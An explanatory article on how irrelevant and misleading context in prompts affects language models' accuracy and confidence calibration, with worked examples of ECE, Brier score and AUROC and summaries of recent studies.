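# How irrelevant and misleading context affects the calibration of language models

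## What do calibrated confidence and distracting context mean?

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. People and software use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

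Exam questions contain roughly what the solver needs, but questions in daily use often come with extra text, such as a pasted email thread, search results, or the user's guess at the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software deliberately adds text to the model's input by fetching passages from a document collection, and some of that text will be useless or wrong. A distractor is added text that should not change the right answer but may change the model's answer or its confidence.

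### Where the confidence number comes from

Suppose a model is asked "What is the longest river in France?" and correctly answers "Loire". There are three common ways to get a confidence for that answer, shown here with invented numbers.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it writes "Loire" as "Lo" and "ire", with probabilities 0.75 and 0.96, the whole answer has probability 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72. Long answers get lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.85 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that choices like this affect the measured confidence even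 in multiple-choice tests.

A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is and use the answer it writes, such as "90%". This verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but the number can change with the wording of the request.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 samples name the Loire, four the Seine and two the Rhône, the confidence in the Loire is 0.70. Answers with the same meaning, such as "Loire" and "It's the Loire", have to be counted together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress this point in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

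So one correct answer has a confidence of 0.72, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.70, depending on the method. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless we know which measure of confidence the researchers tested. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count hedging and refusals as signals of confidence. Someone reading a chat window can judge the model's confidence only from the wording of its reply.

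### Calibration and the scores for it

Formally, confidence is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show that 0.8 was the proper confidence for it. Researchers therefore collect many answers, mark each one right (1) or wrong (0), and compute summary scores. Ten invented answers are enough to show how the scores work.

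| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.0484 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.5184 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.1156 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.3364 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.1764 |

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the N answers into M bins of similar confidence, measures the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin B, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

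$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins a fifth wide, answers 1 to 4 have a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.17. The corresponding figures are 0.72 and 0.67 for answers 5 to 7, a gap of about 0.05, and 0.50 and 0.33 for answers 8 to 10, a gap of about 0.17. The weighted average gap, or ECE, is 0.134. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the model is overconfident throughout. The choice of bins matters a lot with so little data. With bins a tenth wide (and boundary values going to the lower bin), the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.234.

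The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.279, so the Brier score is 0.228. Lower scores are better. More than a third of the total comes from answer 3, the confident mistake.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The six right and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them leaves it at 0.71 but changes the other two scores.

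Lin and colleagues note that calibrated confidence can still be useless. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are right, but nobody could tell from its confidence which six. Its AUROC would be 0.5, with ties counted as half, and its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

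### Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model. It fits a small formula on questions with known answers, then applies that formula to the model's confidence on new questions.

Temperature scaling works on the raw scores (logits) that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. One divides every score z by the same number T, the temperature:

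$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only options are "Loire", with a score of 2, and "Seine", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Loire" gets a probability of 0.88; at a temperature of 2, it gets 0.73. A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence, and one below 1 raises an underconfident model's confidence. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable.

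Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, has two adjustable numbers and works on any confidence score s, including one that the model states in words:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Let s be the log-odds of the stated confidence, and suppose the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.4. A stated 0.90 then becomes 0.71, and a stated 0.50 becomes 0.40. Any positive a keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

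Neither formula has a term for the content of the input. If a model's stated confidence is 0.90 on a clean question and also 0.90 when the input includes a false passage, Platt scaling returns 0.71 in both cases. The correction is reliable only to the extent that later inputs resemble the questions used for fitting.

### Four kinds of added text

"Distractor" covers rather different things, and it is worth keeping them apart. Here is one of each for the French river.

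| Kind | Text added to the question | Bearing on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "The town library closes at six on Fridays." | None |
| Related but insufficient | "The Seine is 777 kilometres long and flows through Paris." | On the topic, but does not settle the question |
| False | "At 1,300 kilometres, the Seine is the longest river in France." | Presents a wrong answer as fact |
| Suggested wrong answer | "I'm fairly sure it's the Seine, but what do you think?" | Pushes a wrong answer without evidence |

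Misleading context consists of false passages and suggested wrong answers. The suggestion doesn't have to come from a user. For example, one distractor in *CaliDist* (2026), a study that uses distraction to correct confidence, is the hint "the correct answer is (c)" inside the prompt.

A model should clearly give the same answer with the same confidence when it sees the library sentence. It is harder to say what it should do in the other cases. A reader who half remembers French geography and then sees a figure in a document has some reason to move towards that figure, and a model is in much the same position. Some loss of confidence in the Loire after a false passage is therefore not obviously a defect, but it is a defect if a model that had just given the right answer confidently agrees with the passage that it's the Seine.

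Related text can even help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, completes the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top continuations were "love" and "football". When the phrase was preceded by a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, they became "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian". The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer is wanted. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the raw score of the correct token, though not in the instruction-tuned version of the model. An experiment that pools related and irrelevant text may therefore average a benefit with a harm.

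### The answer and the confidence can fail separately

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when its input changes. Here, the output includes both the answer and the model's confidence in it. If the model answers "Loire" with 0.90 confidence on the clean question, adding the library sentence could change the answer, the confidence, or both.

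The model might still answer "Loire", but with its confidence reduced to 0.55, so software that accepts answers above 0.8 would now discard a correct answer. Or it might answer "Seine" at 0.90, with its confidence unchanged, and the same software would accept the mistake. A change of answer after a distractor is called an answer flip. A test that only counts right answers would not detect the drop in confidence in the first case. In the second, it would detect the flip but not that the confidence stayed high.

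A model's confidence should therefore respond when the evidence changes or when the model switches to an answer with a different meaning, and stay steady otherwise. This responsiveness is called sensitivity, and a model that always has 0.90 confidence lacks it.

### One irrelevant sentence, and what came after

Research on distraction in language models first examined whether the models still answered correctly. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) picked 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K that a model could solve with at least one of their prompting methods. They created variants by adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem. For instance, they added a remark about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. They checked by hand that the additions did not change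 the correct solutions, then tested two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family on 4,000 of the variants.

With a prompt that demonstrates step-by-step reasoning, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the variants. It solved every variant tested for only 6 of the 100 problems. Part of the drop may come from how the problems were selected. The same model and prompt solved only 60.3% of a broader GSM8K sample, so the 100 problems were ones it happened to get right, and even a harmless rewording might have lowered its accuracy somewhat. But selection does not explain why accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off the topic of the problem and 63.1% when it was on topic.

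Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 samples raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 samples was right, so the correct answer was sometimes present but outvoted. Shi and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their results may bear on agreement-based confidence, which measures the share of samples that give the same answer.

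In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses that looked relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole set, such clauses lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. Shi and colleagues had found that worked examples with distractors helped, but examples containing similar useless clauses did not restore the accuracy of the two small models for which *GSM-Symbolic* describes the result. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that models imitate solution patterns from their training data, where the numbers in a problem are usually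 needed to solve it.

Training can make models somewhat less prone to distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control where the distractors went. Distractors made models worse at both choosing steps and doing arithmetic. Training on strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problems outside the training set. Reasoning at length also helps. In *DAGGER* (2026), which tests mathematics problems in Bangla, distractors lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 (3B) from 53.7% to 13.0% on one problem set. Models specialised for reasoning still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

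The most direct retest is more cheerful. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, went back to the 100 GSM8K problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* and added irrelevant but plausible sentences. The score is accuracy with more weight on heavily altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.980 on clean problems to 0.966, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.943 to 0.947, which is to say nothing happened. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.893 to 0.683. (It had done worse still with the kiwi-style clauses, falling from 91.7% to 54.1%, though prompts and scoring differ between the two studies.)

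I would not conclude from this that the problem has gone away.

*BanglaMATH* (2025) tested the same Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with DeepSeek V3, on Bangla school problems with a distractor that fitted the story and contained exactly one number. Both models often used the irrelevant number in their reasoning, and neither was strongly robust. The two tests differ in language and in the age of their problems. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model trained on a problem and its solution can ignore a distractor without being able to tell what is relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues raised this concern about GSM8K.

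School arithmetic is also easy enough that strong models rarely fail. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, on harder questions, from Olympiad-level mathematics and graduate-level science, set in irrelevant context. It studies how surrounding text shortens a model's reasoning, so it counts the tokens spent on reasoning as well as the right answers.

Misleading additions are still harder for models to handle. Golsefid tested four models from 2024 and 2025 by appending instructions that conflicted with the problem, ranging from a mild "perhaps" to a fake administrator's command. All four scored lower with these instructions: o4-mini fell to 0.871, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.740, GPT-4o-mini to 0.692, and Microsoft's small phi4-mini from 0.723 to 0.561.

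## Why can a model score well on calibration and still be easily swayed?

A calibration score compares confidence with accuracy over one fixed set of answers. It doesn't measure how much the answers or the confidence change when someone adds text to the input. A model can therefore get an excellent score and still switch to a wrong answer when the input includes a false passage.

An easily swayed model can score well on calibration in three ways. The test set may contain no distractors. It may contain them, but the model may be underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on those with distractors, so that the two errors cancel. Or the distractors may change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which can leave every score unchanged.

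### A test set without distractors

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define calibration for a confidence method together with a distribution of questions and answers. Calling a model calibrated therefore means that a particular method of getting its confidence is calibrated on a particular distribution of questions. If those questions were clean exam questions, we can't infer whether the method is calibrated on the same questions with a false passage attached.

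Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and gets 80% of clean questions right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions is 0. When the input includes a false passage, the model gets only 50% right but its confidence is still 0.8, so its ECE on those inputs is 0.3. On a test set in which a share s of the inputs has a false passage, the ECE is 0.3 × s. The same model therefore has an ECE of 0.015 if 5% of the inputs have a false passage, which most people would call excellent, and 0.15 if half of them do.

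Matta and colleagues take the argument to its extreme with a constant confidence, like the 0.6 that had an ECE of zero for the ten answers in the earlier table. They use a variant of ECE, the root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE), which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

Let α be the model's overall accuracy on the test set, and let the method return α for every answer. All N answers then fall into one bin. The mean confidence in that bin is α, and so is the accuracy, so the error is

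$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N}(\alpha-\alpha)^2}=0.$$

A method like this doesn't use the input, so no distractor can change its output. If distractors lower the model's accuracy from α to β, the calibration error on the distracted questions equals the lost accuracy, α − β. In the arithmetic experiment by Shi and colleagues, a constant confidence of 0.95 would have given code-davinci-002 a calibration error of 0 on the clean problems and 0.226 on those with an irrelevant sentence.

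Some real methods produce confidence that is fairly close to constant. Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, how likely its answers to 1,500 short factual questions were to be right. It stated near-certain confidence whether the answers were right or wrong. Its RMSCE was 0.778 and its AUROC was 0.559, barely better than chance. Confidence that is always near 1 can look well calibrated when the model is nearly always right. Earlier papers had found verbalized confidence well calibrated, but Matta and colleagues note that this did not hold on their harder questions.

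Confidence from agreement among 16 samples did much better on the same questions, with an RMSCE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825.

A smaller comparison, with 200 questions per task, covered Llama-3.1-70B and Nemotron, a version of it that Nvidia trained further on human preferences. The extra training slightly reduced the calibration error (RMSCE) of the agreement-based confidence, from 0.365 to 0.325. But the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so the confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

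Matta and colleagues also argue that a method with a perfect score on D can fail badly on some part of D. Their example is the set of wrong answers, where accuracy is zero in every bin and any confidence above zero counts as error. This example is weak because the answers are chosen for being wrong, so a method could pass only by giving every wrong answer a confidence of 0. The argument is stronger for a part of D that we can identify from the input alone, such as the questions that come with a retrieved passage.

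### Overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel

The test set needs to include distractors, but a single calibration score over the whole set may still not show whether they sway the model. The example below uses 100 invented inputs, half of them with a distractor.

| Inputs | Number | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
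| Clean | 50 | 0.7 | 45 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| Distracted | 50 | 0.7 | 25 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.29 |
| All | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

All 100 answers have the same confidence, so they land in the same bin. Their accuracy is 0.7, which matches that confidence, so the pooled ECE is 0. Yet the model is underconfident by 0.2 on the clean inputs and overconfident by 0.2 on the distracted ones, because its confidence stays the same while its accuracy is much lower with distractors.

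The Brier score does register a loss. With a confidence of 0.7 throughout it is

$$0.7\times(0.7-1)^2+0.3\times(0.7-0)^2=0.21.$$

If the confidence were 0.9 on clean inputs and 0.5 on distracted ones, the two groups would have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17 on average. AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. The average Brier score would improve by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 by which the model's confidence is off in each group.

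Only someone who already suspects the distractors will calculate the 0.17. Any model with 70% accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.21 if it gives every answer 70% confidence. The score would be the same if the 50 difficult inputs were the long ones or the ones about chemistry, so it shows that the confidence is missing information but not which information.

Lin and colleagues describe a decomposition, published by Murphy in 1973, that makes this more exact:

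$$\mathrm{BS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\mu(1-\mu)$$

Reliability measures calibration and is 0 when confidence is calibrated. Resolution is higher when confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy μ and is 0.21 when μ is 0.7. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.7 gives a reliability and a resolution of 0. Calibrated confidences of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half also give a reliability of 0, but a resolution of 0.04. ECE is 0 in both cases because it has no counterpart to resolution.

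Statisticians call this kind of shortfall the grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences can be far from the true probabilities on certain types of question. The paper describes itself as the first study of grouping loss in generative models.

Whether errors cancel like this in practice has to be tested. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) began with a simulation of 10,000 points in three clusters. Confidence matched the true probability of success in the first cluster, while the true log-odds were 1 higher in the second and 1 lower in the third. Answers with a confidence of 0.70 were therefore right about 70% of the time in the first cluster, 86% in the second and 46% in the third. With clusters of equal size, the average accuracy is 68%,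 so confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated when the clusters are pooled.

They then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Errors that varied with the kind of input were common, but some combinations of model and benchmark had much the same bias throughout, so the pooled score describes their calibration reasonably well. A low ECE can therefore hide errors that cancel out, but it doesn't always.

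*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models on content moderation, where they decide whether a text is harmful. The token-probability confidence of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, which it often flagged by mistake. Its pooled ECE of 0.368 describes neither group. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE among the ranked models, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful texts.

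This is averaging rather than true cancellation. The split also uses the correct label, so it partly restates which mistakes each model makes. For example, a model that confidently flags nearly everything will look calibrated on harmful texts and badly calibrated on harmless ones. Still, a buyer who chose a moderator by pooled ECE would have picked the one that lets the most harmful material through.

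Lin and colleagues found something closer to the distractor problem in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. By the later steps, an agent's input contains its own earlier outputs and whatever its tools have returned, some of it useless or wrong. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all the points at which they measured confidence hid an overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. Their definition therefore requires calibration at each step separately, so that underconfidence early on can't make up for overconfidence later. (The price is that the figure for step 40 covers only the tasks that lasted 40 steps, which are fewer than those at the start and probably different in kind.)

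### Flips that leave the scores unchanged

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are all calculated from a list of confidences, each paired with whether the answer was right or wrong. The list does not record which question each answer belongs to. Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions, then asks them again with a distractor, and the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7.

| Without the distractor | With the distractor | Questions |
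|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

The model gets 70 of the 100 questions right both with and without the distractor. In both runs the ECE is 0, the Brier score is 0.21 and the AUROC is 0.5. Yet the distractor changed 30 answers, including 15 of the 70 that had been correct, more than a fifth. It may have changed more, since the model could have moved from one wrong answer to another on some of the 15 questions it got wrong in both runs.

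The example uses a constant confidence only to simplify the arithmetic. The scores also stay the same when confidence varies across questions, provided that the confidence on each question doesn't change and that, at each confidence level, as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The number of flips that can go unnoticed in this way depends on the model's accuracy. If a model has accuracy a in both runs, the share of answers that flip between right and wrong is at most twice the smaller of a and 1 − a. At 70% accuracy, up to 60 answers in 100 can flip without changing the accuracy. At 95%, the limit is 10. Steady accuracy is therefore decent evidence of steady answers on an easy test, such as the school arithmetic on which the newest models' accuracy barely fell, but much weaker evidence on a hard test.

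Gains and losses would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Misleading text pushes answers mostly one way, so accuracy visibly falls. Irrelevant or loosely related text is more likely to help on some questions and hurt on others. Even when the gains and losses don't cancel, the net change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. If accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, anywhere from 5 to 65 answers in 100 could have switched between right and wrong.

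Expected calibration error (ECE) can even improve when inputs are manipulated. It fell in some tests of Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-70B in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025), probably because the manipulated inputs lowered the confidence of an overconfident model.

In a hypothetical example, a model is 0.95 confident in every answer and gets 70% right, so its ECE is 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.2725. With some added text, its confidence drops to 0.75 and its accuracy to 60%, so its ECE falls to 0.15 and its Brier score to 0.2625. Both scores are better, even though the model gets fewer answers right. A lower ECE after a distractor is added is therefore not evidence that the model resisted it.

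One can see this only by comparing answers to the same question or to closely related ones. Matta and colleagues did this with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking the whole question, then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only for the second. The shorter task can't be harder, so confidence should not fall, but confidence measured by agreement among samples fell for 31.0% of the questions.

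Part of that figure may be noise, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem may be the use of agreement among samples as a measure of confidence, rather than the model itself. Whatever the cause, no calibration score would have revealed the effect, because it appears only when two versions of a question are compared.

In one experiment, telling LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to think step by step lowered its calibration error (RMSCE) from 0.271 to 0.212. But the average difference in its confidence between two wordings of the same question, already very large at 0.498, fell only to 0.488. Although the comparison used only 200 questions per task and tested rewordings rather than distractors, it is a direct counterexample to the idea that better calibration brings steadier confidence.

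### Good scores without looking at the answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the Brier score and AUROC, even together, can fail to expose a confidence method that ignores the model's answer.

One simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer is right with probability q = 1 − d. One of the confidence estimators tested returns q. It uses only the question's difficulty, so it gives all ten answers the same confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

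The scores follow from short calculations. Among answers with confidence q, a share q is right, by construction, so the calibration error is 0 apart from sampling noise. For the Brier score, an answer to a question with success rate q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q). Averaging over all questions gives

$$\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{6}\approx 0.17.$$

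For AUROC one needs to know how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. Right answers come more often from easy questions, so their confidences have density 2q. The confidences of wrong answers have density 2(1 − q), and the share of them below q is 2q − q². The chance that a right answer has the higher confidence is then

$$\int_0^1 2q\,(2q-q^2)\,dq=\frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83.$$

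Xia and colleagues obtained the same values from their simulation, apart from an ECE of 0.01. They compared this estimator with three others.

| Confidence estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Success rate q of the question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

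An AUROC of 0.83 is slightly above the 0.825 that Matta and colleagues measured for the best of their three methods. The two figures come from quite different questions, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Even the estimator that tosses a weighted coin gets 0.67, because it returns 1 more often for easy questions than for hard ones.

If the model answers the earlier question about the longest river in France correctly 70% of the time, this estimator gives both "Loire" and "Seine" a confidence of 0.7. When a distractor flips the answer from one to the other, the confidence stays at 0.7. Xia and colleagues propose separate measures for whether confidence stays steady under rewording and whether it changes with the meaning of the answer.

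The simulation favors the difficulty-only estimator because its questions range from trivial to hopeless. Across such a wide range, sorting questions by difficulty does much to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the success rates were instead spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the same estimator would still have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.207 and its AUROC only 0.58. A high AUROC on a benchmark with a broad mix of questions can therefore come largely from telling easy questions from hard ones. AUROC is a better measure of whether confidence reflects the answer when the questions are similar in difficulty.

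### Calibration within each kind of context

Calibration is still worth measuring. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method. The usual scores require only the confidence in each answer and whether it is right, and most benchmarks already supply both.

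Calibration is still worth testing, because two models that are each right 90% of the time are not equally useful if only one of them has low confidence in its wrong answers. Developers have hardly begun to report calibration, so it would be odd to give up on it now.

A better course is to report calibration separately for clean inputs, inputs with irrelevant text, inputs with false passages and inputs with a suggested wrong answer. The requirement becomes

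$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{context}=g)=p$$

for every confidence p and every kind of context g. A missing kind of distractor then shows up as an empty row in the table of results. Opposite errors can't cancel between rows either. In the example with 50 clean and 50 distracted inputs, the pooled ECE of 0 gives way to two figures of 0.2, and anyone can see that the confidence failed to respond to the distractor.

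The general version, multicalibration, requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and cites theoretical work in which a small, well-chosen collection of groups brings a predictor close to the best attainable one. In the example above, two groups are enough to lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, the best possible for a predictor based only on whether an input has a distractor.

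ECE comes out too high in small groups because it counts chance variation as error. Even if every answer has a confidence of 0.7 and a 0.7 chance of being correct, accuracy in a sample will differ from 0.7 by luck. The average gap is about 0.05 with 50 answers and about 0.11 with 10. *Safety-Flag* uses pooled ECE as its main measure for this reason. An evaluation with several kinds of context, each split into ten confidence bins, needs thousands of answers to distinguish a gap of a few hundredths from chance.

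Someone also has to know which group each input belongs to. Researchers know this in an experiment because they added the distractors themselves, but deployed software rarely has labels showing which passages are false.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar try to find the groups automatically. For each question with a known answer, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome (1 or 0) to get an error. Then they train a small neural network to place inputs close together when their errors tend to go in the same direction. The average error among an input's neighbours estimates how overconfident or underconfident the model is on inputs of that sort. If each input's only neighbour were itself, the method would memorise individual errors, so the training penalises neighbourhoods that are too small.

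In the simulation with three clusters, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors, although the method had no access to the cluster labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also used the estimates to correct the model's confidence. In the regions with the largest errors, they report better results than temperature scaling, which applies the same correction to all inputs with the same confidence.

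Separate calibration scores for each context still don't show whether answers flipped. In the example with 100 questions asked twice, the model is right on 70 questions in each run, always with a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated both with and without the distracting context, even though 30 answers changed. Better confidence estimates won't help, because the confidence in each run already matches the accuracy of that run.

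A model can also be perfectly calibrated in every context and still lose much of its accuracy to distractors. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 on clean inputs, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on inputs with distractors, where it is right half the time. Software that discards answers below 0.8 would discard every answer to an input with a distractor, which is better than accepting confident mistakes. But the user would lose correct answers that the model would have given without the distractor. To measure that loss, researchers have to run every question with and without the distractor and record which answers change.

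## What happens to confidence when passages in the input are irrelevant or false?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked models the same questions with a good passage alone and with false or irrelevant passages added. False passages made the answers much worse but barely changed the models' stated confidence. Irrelevant passages raised confidence, although they contained nothing to justify the increase.

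The study covers four small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B date from 2024. DeepSeek made the other two in early 2025 by training a Llama and a Qwen model on the output of its reasoning model R1. These are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, called R1-Llama and R1-Qwen below.

### Ordinary search results

The questions came from four public datasets. Natural Questions contains real search queries, HotpotQA and Bamboogle have questions that need two facts, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning. For each question, a search program fetched three passages from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues tried BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, which matches meaning. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

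All four models were badly calibrated, with average ECE ranging from 0.409 for Llama with keyword search to 0.583 for R1-Qwen with Contriever. ECE was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA and between 0.57 and 0.76 on Bamboogle. Part of that difference is probably because StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time, which limits how overconfident a model can be.

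The models were worse calibrated without the search results. With a plain prompt and no passages, average ECE was between 0.538 and 0.682. Passages from the keyword search lowered it to between 0.418 and 0.520. Liu and colleagues suggest that the passages help a model recall relevant knowledge and recognize gaps in it. A simpler possible explanation is that passages containing the answer raise accuracy, and a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated when it is right more often.

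### Adding bad passages to a good one

Ordinary search results mix good and bad passages in unknown proportions, so Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They gave the model a passage that supports the right answer, either alone or with two more passages that were both irrelevant, both related but insufficient, or both false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages, at about the same length as the supporting passage.

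The table averages the results over the four datasets and over the three possible positions of the good passage.

| Passages in the input | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | R1-Llama ECE | R1-Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two false | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

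Liu and colleagues report that false passages raised ECE on Natural Questions and Bamboogle by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for R1-Llama. These must be percentage points, which means Llama's ECE roughly quadrupled from 0.105. A relative rise of 31.6% would have brought it to only 0.138, but the results by position lie between 0.365 and 0.490.

With irrelevant passages, the table shows that AUROC fell for both models, by a reported 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for R1-Llama, though it is less clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Irrelevant text lowered Llama's AUROC more than related text did, which would be unexpected if the models were simply confusing similar topics.

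False passages usually did less harm when the good passage came last, but ECE stayed high wherever the good passage was placed.

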